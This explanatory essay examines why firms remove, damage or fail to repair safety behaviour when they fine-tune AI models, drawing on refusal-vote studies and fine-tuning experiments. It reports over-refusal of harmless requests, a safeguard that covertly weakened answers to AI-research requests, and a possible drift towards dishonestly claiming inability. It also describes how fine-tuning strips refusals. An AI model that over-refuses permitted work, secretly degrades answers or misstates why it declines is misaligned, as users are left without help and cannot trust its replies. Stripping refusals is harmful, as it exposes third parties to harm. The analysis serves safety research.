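# Commercial incentives to remove safety behaviour from fine-tuned AI models

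## Fine-tuning, safety behaviour and the firms involved

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples or rewards, to suit it to a purpose. A bank may fine-tune a general-purpose language model to pick out relevant financial news, a legal publisher may do so to draft documents, and a shop may do so to answer customers in its own tone. The original model normally comes with safety behaviour, which its developer has trained into it to avoid harm, such as refusing dangerous requests, warning users and not deceiving them. Fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour. Sometimes a firm weakens it on purpose, because customers prefer a model that refuses less. A firm may also weaken it by accident and leave it unrepaired, because the repair would cost money without bringing in revenue.

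A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Refusing a harmless request is an over-refusal, which denies the user help without improving safety. "Safeguards" include both safety behaviour and protections outside the model, such as filters that screen messages and staff or software that monitor accounts. Fine-tuning changes only the model, so a filter keeps working until the firm that runs it switches it off or somebody runs the model elsewhere without it.

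### Why training for one purpose disturbs another

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. In fine-tuning, the customer supplies sample requests with the replies it wants, and the training software repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters until such replies become more probable. In its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tells customers to build a dataset that determines what "good" looks like. It requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Customers then test the new model on examples held back from the same dataset, so the test includes dangerous requests only if the customer put some in the dataset.

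A model's safety behaviour shares parameters with its other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe general and harmful knowledge as occupying one parameter space after the first, general stage of training. On their account, safety training mostly teaches the model to route harmful requests to a refusal. Later training on ordinary questions can disrupt this routing while leaving the knowledge intact, which would explain why refusals fell much further than task performance in their experiments. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) finds a smaller-scale overlap in some internal components, which carry signals for both refusal and invented facts, so training that suppresses invention can also suppress refusal.

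This kind of interference also affects abilities unrelated to safety. Thinking Machines displays an MIT experiment on the product page for its fine-tuning service, *Tinker*. Standard fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 63.2%, while its average score on six earlier abilities fell from 65.5% to 56.0%. A customer will notice a loss like that if its product depends on the ability, but a lost refusal becomes apparent only when somebody makes a dangerous request.

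Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning interferes with safety more often than chance would suggest, because training does not change the parameters at random. A random change to a model's billions of parameters would almost certainly miss the few directions on which safety seems to depend. Suppose Δθ is the total change in the parameters, and F is a matrix that measures how sharply the model's safe replies lose probability as the parameters move. For small changes, the loss of safety is about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ, which is close to zero unless Δθ has some component in the few steep directions. The first training steps may have none, but the curvature of the new task then bends the path towards those directions. The component grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ is the strength of the coupling between the task and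 the safety-critical parameters. The loss of safety depends on the square of that component, so it grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where λ is the steepness. Doubling a short training run would multiply this lower bound by sixteen.

In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that the model starts out exactly as safe as its developer intended and that the coupling exists. It therefore explains how harmless training can make a model less safe, but not how often this happens. Experiments have shown that it does happen, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarised the findings for two early models.

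### Two aims that sometimes conflict

Developers commonly train an assistant to be helpful, by doing what the user wants and doing it well, and harmless, by not causing or assisting harm. Early papers discussed how these goals can conflict. When an assistant gave exaggerated replies to mildly sensitive questions, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) attributed them to too much training for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022) noted that an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

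Training a model to be helpful conflicts only partly with training it to be harmless. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models trained for only one of these aims mostly did best on tests of that aim, and training for both produced tension within the model. However, some helpfulness tests penalise answers that look useful but are misleading or imprecise, and models trained for harmlessness did better on these than models trained for helpfulness. If the same holds for chatbots, a firm that trains caution away may also lose some accuracy, which would matter to its customers.

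A helpful-only model has had only the first kind of training, so it follows instructions but nobody has trained it to refuse harmful ones. A safeguard-removed model used to refuse harmful instructions, but somebody has deliberately altered it so that it no longer does.

### From the developer to the traveller

Suppose a travel agency wants a chatbot to answer questions and sell trips. The chain begins with the developer, the firm that trains the original general-purpose model. Some developers keep the model's parameters secret and do the fine-tuning on their own computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes how these developers charge for it. The customer pays a fine-tuning fee, usually based on the amount of training data, and then a usage fee for the text that goes in and out of the finished model. The paper gives the example of Harvey's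 and Thomson Reuters' legal assistants, which are built on OpenAI's models. Under this arrangement, the developer earns more when people use the adapted product more.

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business, at least in its self-serve form. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. So the agency chooses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and change, and the model's developer may earn nothing from the agency.

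The next firm involved is the fine-tuning service, which fine-tunes models on its own computers for paying customers. Suppose the agency has 5,000 old conversations averaging 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and trains the model on them three times, for a total of 12 million tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* for November 2026 lists training of Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, at $4.103 per million tokens. The job costs about $49, and the agency can download the resulting model. Together AI, a competing service, also charges by the token for training, with a $4 minimum for most models, and bills by the minute for running the finished model. It refunds jobs that fail, but keeps its fee for a job that runs to completion, even if the resulting model can no longer refuse anything.

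The customer cases that Thinking Machines advertises are decent evidence that better performance and lower running costs sell. The investment firm Bridgewater got a model that sorted financial information with 84.66% accuracy, against 78.2% for a leading general model, at about a fourteenth of the running cost. Other customers report faster searches, better forecasts and more tasks completed. None of the commercial cases gives a figure for refusals or warnings after training, and advertisements are poor evidence of what happened to safety in those models.

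The agency is the downstream firm, meaning that it adapts a developer's model and sells or uses the result. Its income comes from commission on bookings. There are many such firms. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets clients modify the models, grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, though not every client will have modified a model.

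The chain ends with the user, who might be a father asking the chatbot how to take his daughter abroad without her mother finding out. The original model would have declined and mentioned the rules on parental consent. The fine-tuned model, trained on thousands of conversations that end in a sale, would find two seats on a morning flight. The agency would earn its commission, and the service would already have its $49. The daughter and her mother, who were party to none of these transactions, would suffer the harm.

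Economists call this an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. Who counts as an outsider depends on the sale. If the chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that she needs no visa, she may demand a refund from the agency or book elsewhere next time, because she is its customer. But she is an outsider to the earlier sale between the service and the agency, and the service loses nothing.

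Let b be what the agency gains from a less cautious chatbot, c the losses it expects to bear through refunds, lawsuits and lost business, and e the harm it expects outsiders to bear. The agency profits whenever b is greater than c, but society as a whole loses whenever b is less than c + e. With invented figures of $2,000 a year for b, $500 for c and $5,000 for e, the agency gains $1,500 while society as a whole loses $3,500. Liability and insurance, where they work, shift part of e into c.

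Nobody has good figures for how much harm modified models cause. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm as of March 2025, and suggested that one reason may be the difficulty of tracing a harm to the modification. Cases could be scarce because there is little harm or because nobody traces it, so their scarcity doesn't show how large the problem is or how much a firm ought to spend on it.

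The agency may not even know what it has bought. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. About three quarters had fields specific to safety, but these often held general disclaimers, with no account of how the developer had tested the model or when its safety behaviour failed. A model's popularity did not predict how thoroughly its developer documented these things. Documentation is only a proxy for safety, but if downloads do not rise with its quality, a developer gains few users by documenting a model carefully.

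### Three routes from profit to weaker safeguards

Commercial motives can lead firms to remove safeguards deliberately, damage them as a side effect of fine-tuning, or neglect to repair them. These three problems call for different evidence and different remedies, but people often mistakenly use evidence of one to prove another.

Firms deliberately remove safety behaviour because buyers want it removed. The agency might order a chatbot that never declines a request after counting the bookings it lost to refusals. Some firms go further and openly sell models with the safeguards removed. Showing that this route matters requires evidence of demand: what buyers ask for, what they pay, and which version they choose when offered both. A remedy has to change the payoff, either by making removal more expensive or by offering a model that over-refuses so rarely that few buyers want one without safeguards.

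Side-effect damage is the unintended weakening of safety behaviour during fine-tuning. For example, a travel agency might train its chatbot to close sales and inadvertently make it less likely to warn travellers about dangerous destinations. Establishing this requires measuring the same model's safety behaviour before and after commercial training, with nothing else changed; sales figures are not enough. The remedies are largely technical, such as training methods that disturb safety behaviour less. A fine alone would do little if the firm had no way to prevent the damage.

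Neglected repair means leaving safety behaviour unrepaired after fine-tuning has damaged it. Finding the damage takes tests that the agency's customers never asked for, and fixing it takes more training, which risks making the model refuse legitimate requests. The repair may need little data, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a small number of safety examples. Getting anyone to test for the damage may therefore be harder than repairing it. The relevant evidence is who tests, what contracts require, and what firms do about faults they know of. Remedies have to give somebody a duty or a reason to pay for testing and repair.

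Public model documentation offers a hint about this last route. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 public derivatives of four small open-weight models. After a keyword filter, an AI judge found 1,067 whose documentation stated the fine-tuning task and 147, about one in eighteen of the whole collection, that mentioned any safety-related intent or measure. The count of 147 may miss safety work, since some makers may have tested their models without writing it down. It may also include models whose stated "safety measure" was the removal of refusals, since Han and Takahashi marked such a model as having a safety note in their own selection. Many of the makers are probably hobbyists with no commercial motive.

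A single firm can also follow more than one of these routes. Suppose the agency learns in March that its chatbot has stopped giving warnings, sees that bookings are up, and decides by June to leave the chatbot as it is. The warnings were lost by accident, but the agency has now chosen not to restore them, even though it has done no further training. The distinction that Williams and colleagues draw between intentional and unintentional increases in risk describes the training well but doesn't cover this later decision.

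### Political censorship and protection against harm

Sellers describe models with their safeguards removed as "uncensored" or, after one technique for suppressing refusals, "abliterated". "Uncensored" can also mean that political censorship has been removed. A developer may train a model to avoid subjects that a government finds unwelcome, as when a Chinese model will not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Such refusals protect a government from criticism, and removing them gives users back information and argument. A refusal to help someone poison a relative, however, protects a person from injury, and removing it gives users help with a crime.

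Both products are available in the same market. The larger models that Han and Takahashi selected include a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 made for "political re-alignment" and a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "Uncensored" in its name, described in its documentation as having default refusals removed. Counting downloads of models labelled "uncensored" would therefore overstate the demand for help with harmful acts, and banning everything sold under that label would also ban models that merely discuss history. Some refusals, such as refusals to write fiction about sex between adults, fit neither category.

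Fine-tuning a model for a political purpose may also change its behaviour on other subjects. As Han and Takahashi summarise it, the documentation of the re-aligned Qwen model promises "fewer refusals" without limiting them to politics. If refusal depends on a few shared directions in the parameters, training a model to answer freely on one subject could make it refuse less on others. A seller who wants to remove only censorship therefore has to test dangerous requests separately.

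## How refusals cost a model its users

A firm has a commercial reason to remove refusals if they drive customers away. Much of the public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena, and now Arena), a website where anyone can type a request and get replies from two randomly chosen models. The user picks the better reply or calls a tie, and learns which models wrote the replies only after voting.

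### Votes against refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each consisting of one request and two replies. The study divides replies into five types. An ethical refusal declines the task on legal, moral or safety grounds, as when a model will not explain how to hack a computer. A technical refusal cites something the model cannot do, such as looking up today's gold price. Ethical and technical disclaimers state the same reservations but still attempt the task, and all other replies count as normal. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model was 88% accurate on a test set. Ethical refusals made up under 3% of all replies.

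Normal replies won 36% of their comparisons, lost 33% and tied the rest. Ethical refusals won 8% and lost 51%. Technical refusals won 16%, so users seem to mind less when a model can't help than when it won't. Against normal replies, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13% and ethical disclaimers 27%. The higher rate for disclaimers suggests that users object much more to the missing help than to the expression of concern.

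Wording made some difference. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the subject of the request was associated with a further 1.6 points. Length is a crude measure, since the extra text may be an explanation, a suggested alternative or just padding. Experiments such as *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) directly test different ways of refusing.

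Users were also somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly harmful. Pasch ran the requests that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. The rate reached 15% for illegal activity and 17% for hate speech (from only 41 cases), but only 5% for sexual or violent content. Even when the request was flagged, refusals lost at least twice as often as they won.

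The tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. The tool can miss dangerous requests, but a good part of the penalty probably comes from refusals of harmless requests.

Suppose a model that never refuses wins 36% of its comparisons, and its developer then trains it to refuse 5% of requests on ethical grounds. If those refusals won 8% of comparisons and its other responses still won 36%, its average would be 0.95 × 36% + 0.05 × 8% = 34.6%, a fall of 1.4 points. A role-play model, whose users make risky requests far more often, might refuse 30% of all requests, and its average would fall to 27.6%.

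These falls don't measure how much refusing would change a model's popularity. The 36% and the 8% come from different requests and probably from different kinds of people, and somebody who asks for a cruel joke may be hard to please whatever the reply. The 4% figure avoids part of this problem because both models received the same request, but the one that answered may have been the better model. Pasch's regression controls for which models were competing and how long their replies were, and still finds that an ethical refusal is associated with a win rate about 37 points lower. It doesn't control for what the user asked, or show how the refusing model would have done if it had answered, since its answer might have been poor.

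The data also reflect people's decisions to use Arena and to vote at all, as Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. If a refusal annoys people into voting, the votes will exaggerate how much users in general mind refusals.

### From a refusal to lost revenue

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to a causal estimate by using the randomness in chatbots' output. A model may refuse a request once and comply with the same request the next time. In one set of logs, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a story in which a film character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If chance alone determined which users were refused, any systematic difference between their later behaviour and that of other users is an effect of the refusal.

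Kireyev applied this idea to public logs of conversations with 15 models, and measured whether the user sent another message after the first reply. The method also adjusts for the content and riskiness of each request, to make fuller use of the data. Thirteen combinations of model and user group gave reasonably precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

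Adjusting for the type of request makes a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13B, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after other replies. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever reply they get. Pasch's gap might also shrink under a similar correction, though votes and continued conversations measure different things.

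How likely a refusal is to drive users away also depends on who is asking. After a refusal by GPT-4o, general users were 7.6 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation, but the drop was only 2.9 points in a sample of risky requests. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users were if anything more likely to write again after a refusal. This hardly suggests they were satisfied, since 78% of their non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the request.

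Kireyev's logs record what users did within one conversation, not whether they came back the next week. Kireyev does cite an earlier study of a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress. Those failures probably had little to do with safety, and they may not have caused the departures. The users in Kireyev's logs were also mostly enthusiasts and testers trying chatbots for free, so the percentages from those logs may not apply to paying customers.

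Arena's voters don't pay anything either. How much a firm loses when a user gives up depends on how it charges. A developer that bills by the token earns very little from a two-sentence refusal. One that charges a flat monthly fee saves on computing if the user gives up but doesn't cancel. The travel agency from the previous section loses money only if the conversation would have ended in a booking.

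Suppose the agency's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and refuses something in 2% of them, and each refusal makes the customer 10 percentage points less likely to continue, which is within Kireyev's range. The agency then loses 20 conversations a month. If two of those would have led to bookings worth $80 each in commission, refusals cost it about $1,900 a year, close to the $2,000 assumed earlier for b, the agency's gain from a less cautious chatbot. A companion app with the same traffic that refuses something in 30% of conversations would lose 300 a month, so it has far more reason to look for another model.

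A company that pays to use a developer's model in its app usually cannot change how often the model refuses, but it can switch to another developer or fine-tune an open-weight model to refuse less. Kireyev's method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so even a small firm can now estimate how many users its refusals put off. Kireyev warns that firms could use the method to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests. The conversation logs don't measure the harm that refusals prevent.

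### Where the risky requests go

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena votes to estimate how people choose between models with different refusal rates. They modelled users as choosing whether to make safe or risky requests and which language model would serve them best, given the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones, but they gave better replies and still had larger market shares. However, their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for the risky requests.

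Suppose a user values an answer from the proprietary model at 10, an answer from the open model at 7, and a refusal at 0. Neither model refuses safe requests, so the user takes those to the proprietary model. The proprietary model refuses half of all risky requests and the open model refuses a tenth, so the expected value of a risky request is 5 with the proprietary model and 6.3 with the open model. The user therefore takes risky requests to the open model.

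If a regulator made both models refuse half of all risky requests, the expected values would become 5 for the proprietary model and 3.5 for the open one, and the proprietary model would win this business as well. It would also win if both refused only a tenth, by 9 to 6.3. The open model's only advantage was that it refused less, and any uniform rule removes that advantage. Kireyev and Vitorino therefore conclude that uniform rules could increase market concentration in favour of proprietary models.

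The London School of Economics offers only the paper's abstract, which gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The paper also estimates market shares by modelling votes on free replies, not sales. But if the result is right, a strict developer loses mainly risky requests, so it has less incentive to drop safeguards than Pasch's win rates suggest. The developer's refusals also prevent less harm than they appear to, because some users take the same request to a model that will answer it.

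### When another model does the grading

Developers often use a language model instead of people to judge another model's replies, both to test models and to train them. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same 49,938 comparisons to two such judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each type of reply won, lost and tied; some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

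| Type of reply | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when people were. Part of the difference comes from ties, which GPT-4o declared less often than people for every type of reply. Ethical refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with people. When both models refused, people may have called a tie where GPT-4o picked a winner. However, a gap remained in Pasch's regressions, which account for what the other model did. An ethical refusal was associated with a win rate 32 points lower when people judged, 23 points lower when Llama did and 12 points lower when GPT-4o did.

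A firm that fine-tunes on its users' votes will therefore train its model away from ethical refusals more strongly than a firm that uses an automated judge. Both will discourage refusals, since every grader preferred normal replies. The graders' rankings differed only on the two kinds of refusal: people preferred technical refusals, while both automated judges preferred ethical ones. Training on people's votes could thus teach a model to claim it can't help when it is declining on principle, which would please users more but be less honest.

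Models do not seem to have moved that way yet. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of 3,200 replies, found that most models still justify their refusals on ethical grounds. Automated grading during training may be one reason. Pasch suggests it could create a feedback loop in which models learn to refuse in ways that other models approve of and users dislike. Pasch did not observe any training, though, and both judge models date from 2024, so newer ones may grade differently.

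### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic met this kind of dissatisfaction when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's safeguards redirected certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model and notified the user. Fortune (2026) reported that another safeguard could deliberately weaken Fable's answers to certain requests for help with developing advanced AI models, without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

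Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that many customers complained that the model refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. The article is about a startup that courts such customers. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable handed over to the older Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, including one where the only message was "hello!". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes his case and reports that Anthropic acknowledged the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

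This 5% is not comparable with the 5% in the worked example, because a session can contain dozens of requests, some interventions were presumably justified, and the customer often got an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. An average is also a poor guide to the experience of biologists, who might meet the safeguards every day while most customers never notice them.

Within days, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible, but it did not remove it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the change on 11 June, and Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison thought it would have been much better to drop that category of refusals entirely. The episode is good evidence that complaints can change how a developer applies its safeguards, but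 weaker evidence that they lead a developer to remove them.

It is hard to tell whether refusals cost Anthropic any customers. The founder of Abliteration.ai, a service that helps people remove models' guardrails, told The Register that Anthropic was betting on people trusting its brand enough to put up with refusals (*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). He has an interest in that bet failing. Customer numbers might have settled the question, but on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the model for all customers to comply. Usage figures for that month would mix people who left over refusals with people who lost access.

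Better information about over-refusals would help buyers as well as researchers. After one of Anthropic's filters locked a Forward Future writer out mid-session, the writer asked the company to publish its thresholds and how often they block ordinary work. At present, buyers who want few over-refusals have to rely largely on anecdotes like Famulare's, and may conclude that the surest way to avoid them is to choose a model with no safeguards.

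### Buyers who put up with caution, or want it

For most users, refusals are probably a minor consideration. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used Arena votes to estimate how much users gained as models improved between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, and for 71% in coding. Fradkin and colleagues examined 128,317 Arena comparisons and found that users valued accuracy more than any other feature of a reply. A developer with the most capable model can therefore refuse more than its rivals do and still compete, which fits Kireyev and Vitorino's finding about market shares. A firm selling a mediocre model lacks this advantage, and refusing less may be one of the few ways it can stand out.

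Caoui also found that users strongly dislike tentative replies. If a firm trains its model on users' preferences, the model may therefore give fewer warnings and sound more confident, whether or not it has become more accurate.

Averages hide large differences between users. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that people would prefer a reply picked from ten models to the best single model's reply 54% of the time if software picked it based only on the request, and 65% of the time if the software also knew the user's tastes. Their list of reply features included length, tables and hedging, but not refusals. If people differ as much over refusals as over these features, a minority who find refusals intolerable could support a seller of less cautious models, even if most people hardly notice refusals.

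Business customers seem fairly tolerant of strict models. Caoui cites research finding that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives firms access to many models, kept choosing closed models even when open ones were cheaper and performed better. Caoui also cites research finding that most firms send the great majority of their requests to a single model. Such a firm may accept an occasional refusal to avoid the trouble of switching. If it does switch, the developer loses nearly all of the firm's business at once, which gives developers a reason to take a large customer's complaints seriously.

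Some businesses would probably pay more for a cautious model, rather than merely tolerate its refusals, because the firm paying for a chatbot and the person using it want different things. There seems to be no published survey in which businesses say they would pay more, and no developer appears to have released figures showing that stricter safeguards helped it keep customers. But a traveller may prefer a chatbot that always gives a confident answer, while the travel agency has to refund her when the answer is wrong. A bank could lose far more from one piece of illegal advice than from a hundred annoyed customers, and a school has obligations to children that Arena votes don't reflect. For buyers like these, c, the loss that the firm itself expects to bear, may well exceed b.

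## How training for customers weakens safeguards unintentionally

When a bank or school fine-tunes a model on its own harmless examples, the training may weaken safety behaviour that the organisation wanted to keep. Training the model on what customers like may also teach it to mislead them.

### Ordinary examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate this effect on a leading commercial model, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They sent each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

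One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly, and from zero to 18.8% with LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers about images. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

The damage varied by topic, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got more harmful answers than others. A firm that checks its new model with two or three questions about weapons might see it refuse them all and wrongly conclude that its safety behaviour has survived.

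Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. Learning new material may overwrite what the model learned in safety training. Or, because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, examples in which the assistant always complies may teach the model to comply at the expense of harmlessness.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment to see how stable the result was. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing every question related to safety. They ran each training job five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the order of the examples. They saved 150 fine-tuned copies at different stages, sent them 440 unsafe requests and counted how many each one fulfilled.

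Fine-tuning on the original answers substantially increased the share of requests fulfilled in every case, but how much depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Even a single copy could give different results when tested twice. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one copy scolded the user in one test and wrote a xenophobic attack in the other.

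This experiment may have a flaw. The paper describes both models as trained to follow instructions, but its footnotes link to versions without that training. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to carry out requests at all, rather than losing safety behaviour.

Fraser and colleagues also tested whether training does the damage regardless of what the examples contain. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then trained it on its own answers. This made it much less harmful than training it on the original answers did, and one pass through its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the new content or style of the examples. This is a problem for commercial customers, who pay for fine-tuning because the original model doesn't give the replies they want.

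The results were different for GPT-4o-mini, which Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The fine-tuned versions fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original, though some of their replies were more abusive. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models, and the job log showed a safety check after training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning alone. It does suggest that a fine-tuning service can prevent much of the loss of safety behaviour.

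### Medical, legal and financial models

Alpaca and Dolly are general collections, but a hospital or law firm would train on narrower data. Medicine is the specialist field with the most published evidence. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on harmless medical questions and answers. The model's refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests fell to between 62% and 67%. Training the same model on a general collection of instructions reduced them to between 60.5% and 65.5%, so the medical subject matter was probably not the cause.

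Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested medical models that others had already published. They wrote 1,100 dangerous questions on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, many phrased as a clinician or forensic scientist might ask them. An AI judge decided whether each answer contained unsafe content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. Two medical models from the same Llama 3.1 family, Aloe and UltraMedical, did so for 23.9% and 61.2%. For 47.5% of the questions, UltraMedical gave concrete guidance that someone could act on.

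A third medical version of Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to only 4.8% of the questions. Li and colleagues measured 4.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.7% for Grok-4.3, all much more capable general models. Medical fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce safety much. But Li and colleagues did not train the medical models themselves, so their comparison can't show which choices explain the differences in safety. The makers may have started from different versions of Llama, some with less safety training than others.

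*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also tested UltraMedical, among other models, on controlling a robot that cares for patients. Medical fine-tuning gave no significant safety benefit overall. It made the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models less safe, but made UltraMedical consistently safer. Perhaps a model can learn to reject dangerous commands to a robot while still answering questions about poisons. The two papers may also have tested different versions of UltraMedical. Either way, a buyer can't rely on one safety score for a model, even within medicine.

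Hospitals need a model to do more than refuse dangerous requests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a medically fine-tuned version of the same size and design. The fine-tuned version did worse on all six safety measures, which included coping with contradictory information, withstanding emotional pressure and treating demographic groups alike. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would not catch these failures, because they affect patients who ask legitimate questions.

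There is less evidence on law and finance, partly because few standard tests exist. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues had to compile their own sets of 201 harmful legal requests and 142 harmful financial ones for *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). A small bank or law firm is unlikely to do the same before it deploys a chatbot. The paper also includes a counterexample from medicine, a medical version of Llama-2 that still refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests in a general test.

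Nearly all these experiments used small open-weight models, which are cheap to train. A travel agency might fine-tune a model of this kind, but the results may not apply well to the largest current models.

### Why a test of the task misses the loss

Guo and colleagues found that refusals can fall much further than performance on the task. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present software that looks for such damage by scoring a model's abilities and refusals separately, with seven standard tests for refusals. They note that the firm that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, because the damage is in that firm's version of the model, not the one the developer released. But a clinic that looked only at its model's medical score would have no reason to suspect that the model had become more dangerous.

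Suppose the travel agency from the earlier sections sets aside 500 of its 5,000 old conversations as a test. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous request, there is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that the test contains none. If it does contain one, a bad reply lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points. Retraining the model with another random seed would probably change the score more.

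A dedicated test would easily detect a large loss of safeguards. Suppose fine-tuning cut a model's refusals of dangerous requests from 90% to 60%. In a test of 50 such requests, the agency would expect about 45 refusals before fine-tuning and 30 afterwards, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A fall of five points is much harder to detect and would take several hundred requests. Because Fraser and colleagues found so much variation between runs, the agency would also have to repeat the test. But the large losses are the most worrying, and any firm that tested for them could find them in an afternoon.

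Customer complaints won't make up for a missing test, because the agency hears about its model's over-refusals much more often than about requests the model should have refused. Travellers may complain or leave when the model refuses a harmless question, as the evidence on refusals suggests. But a traveller who gets help with something dangerous is satisfied, and the person harmed may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

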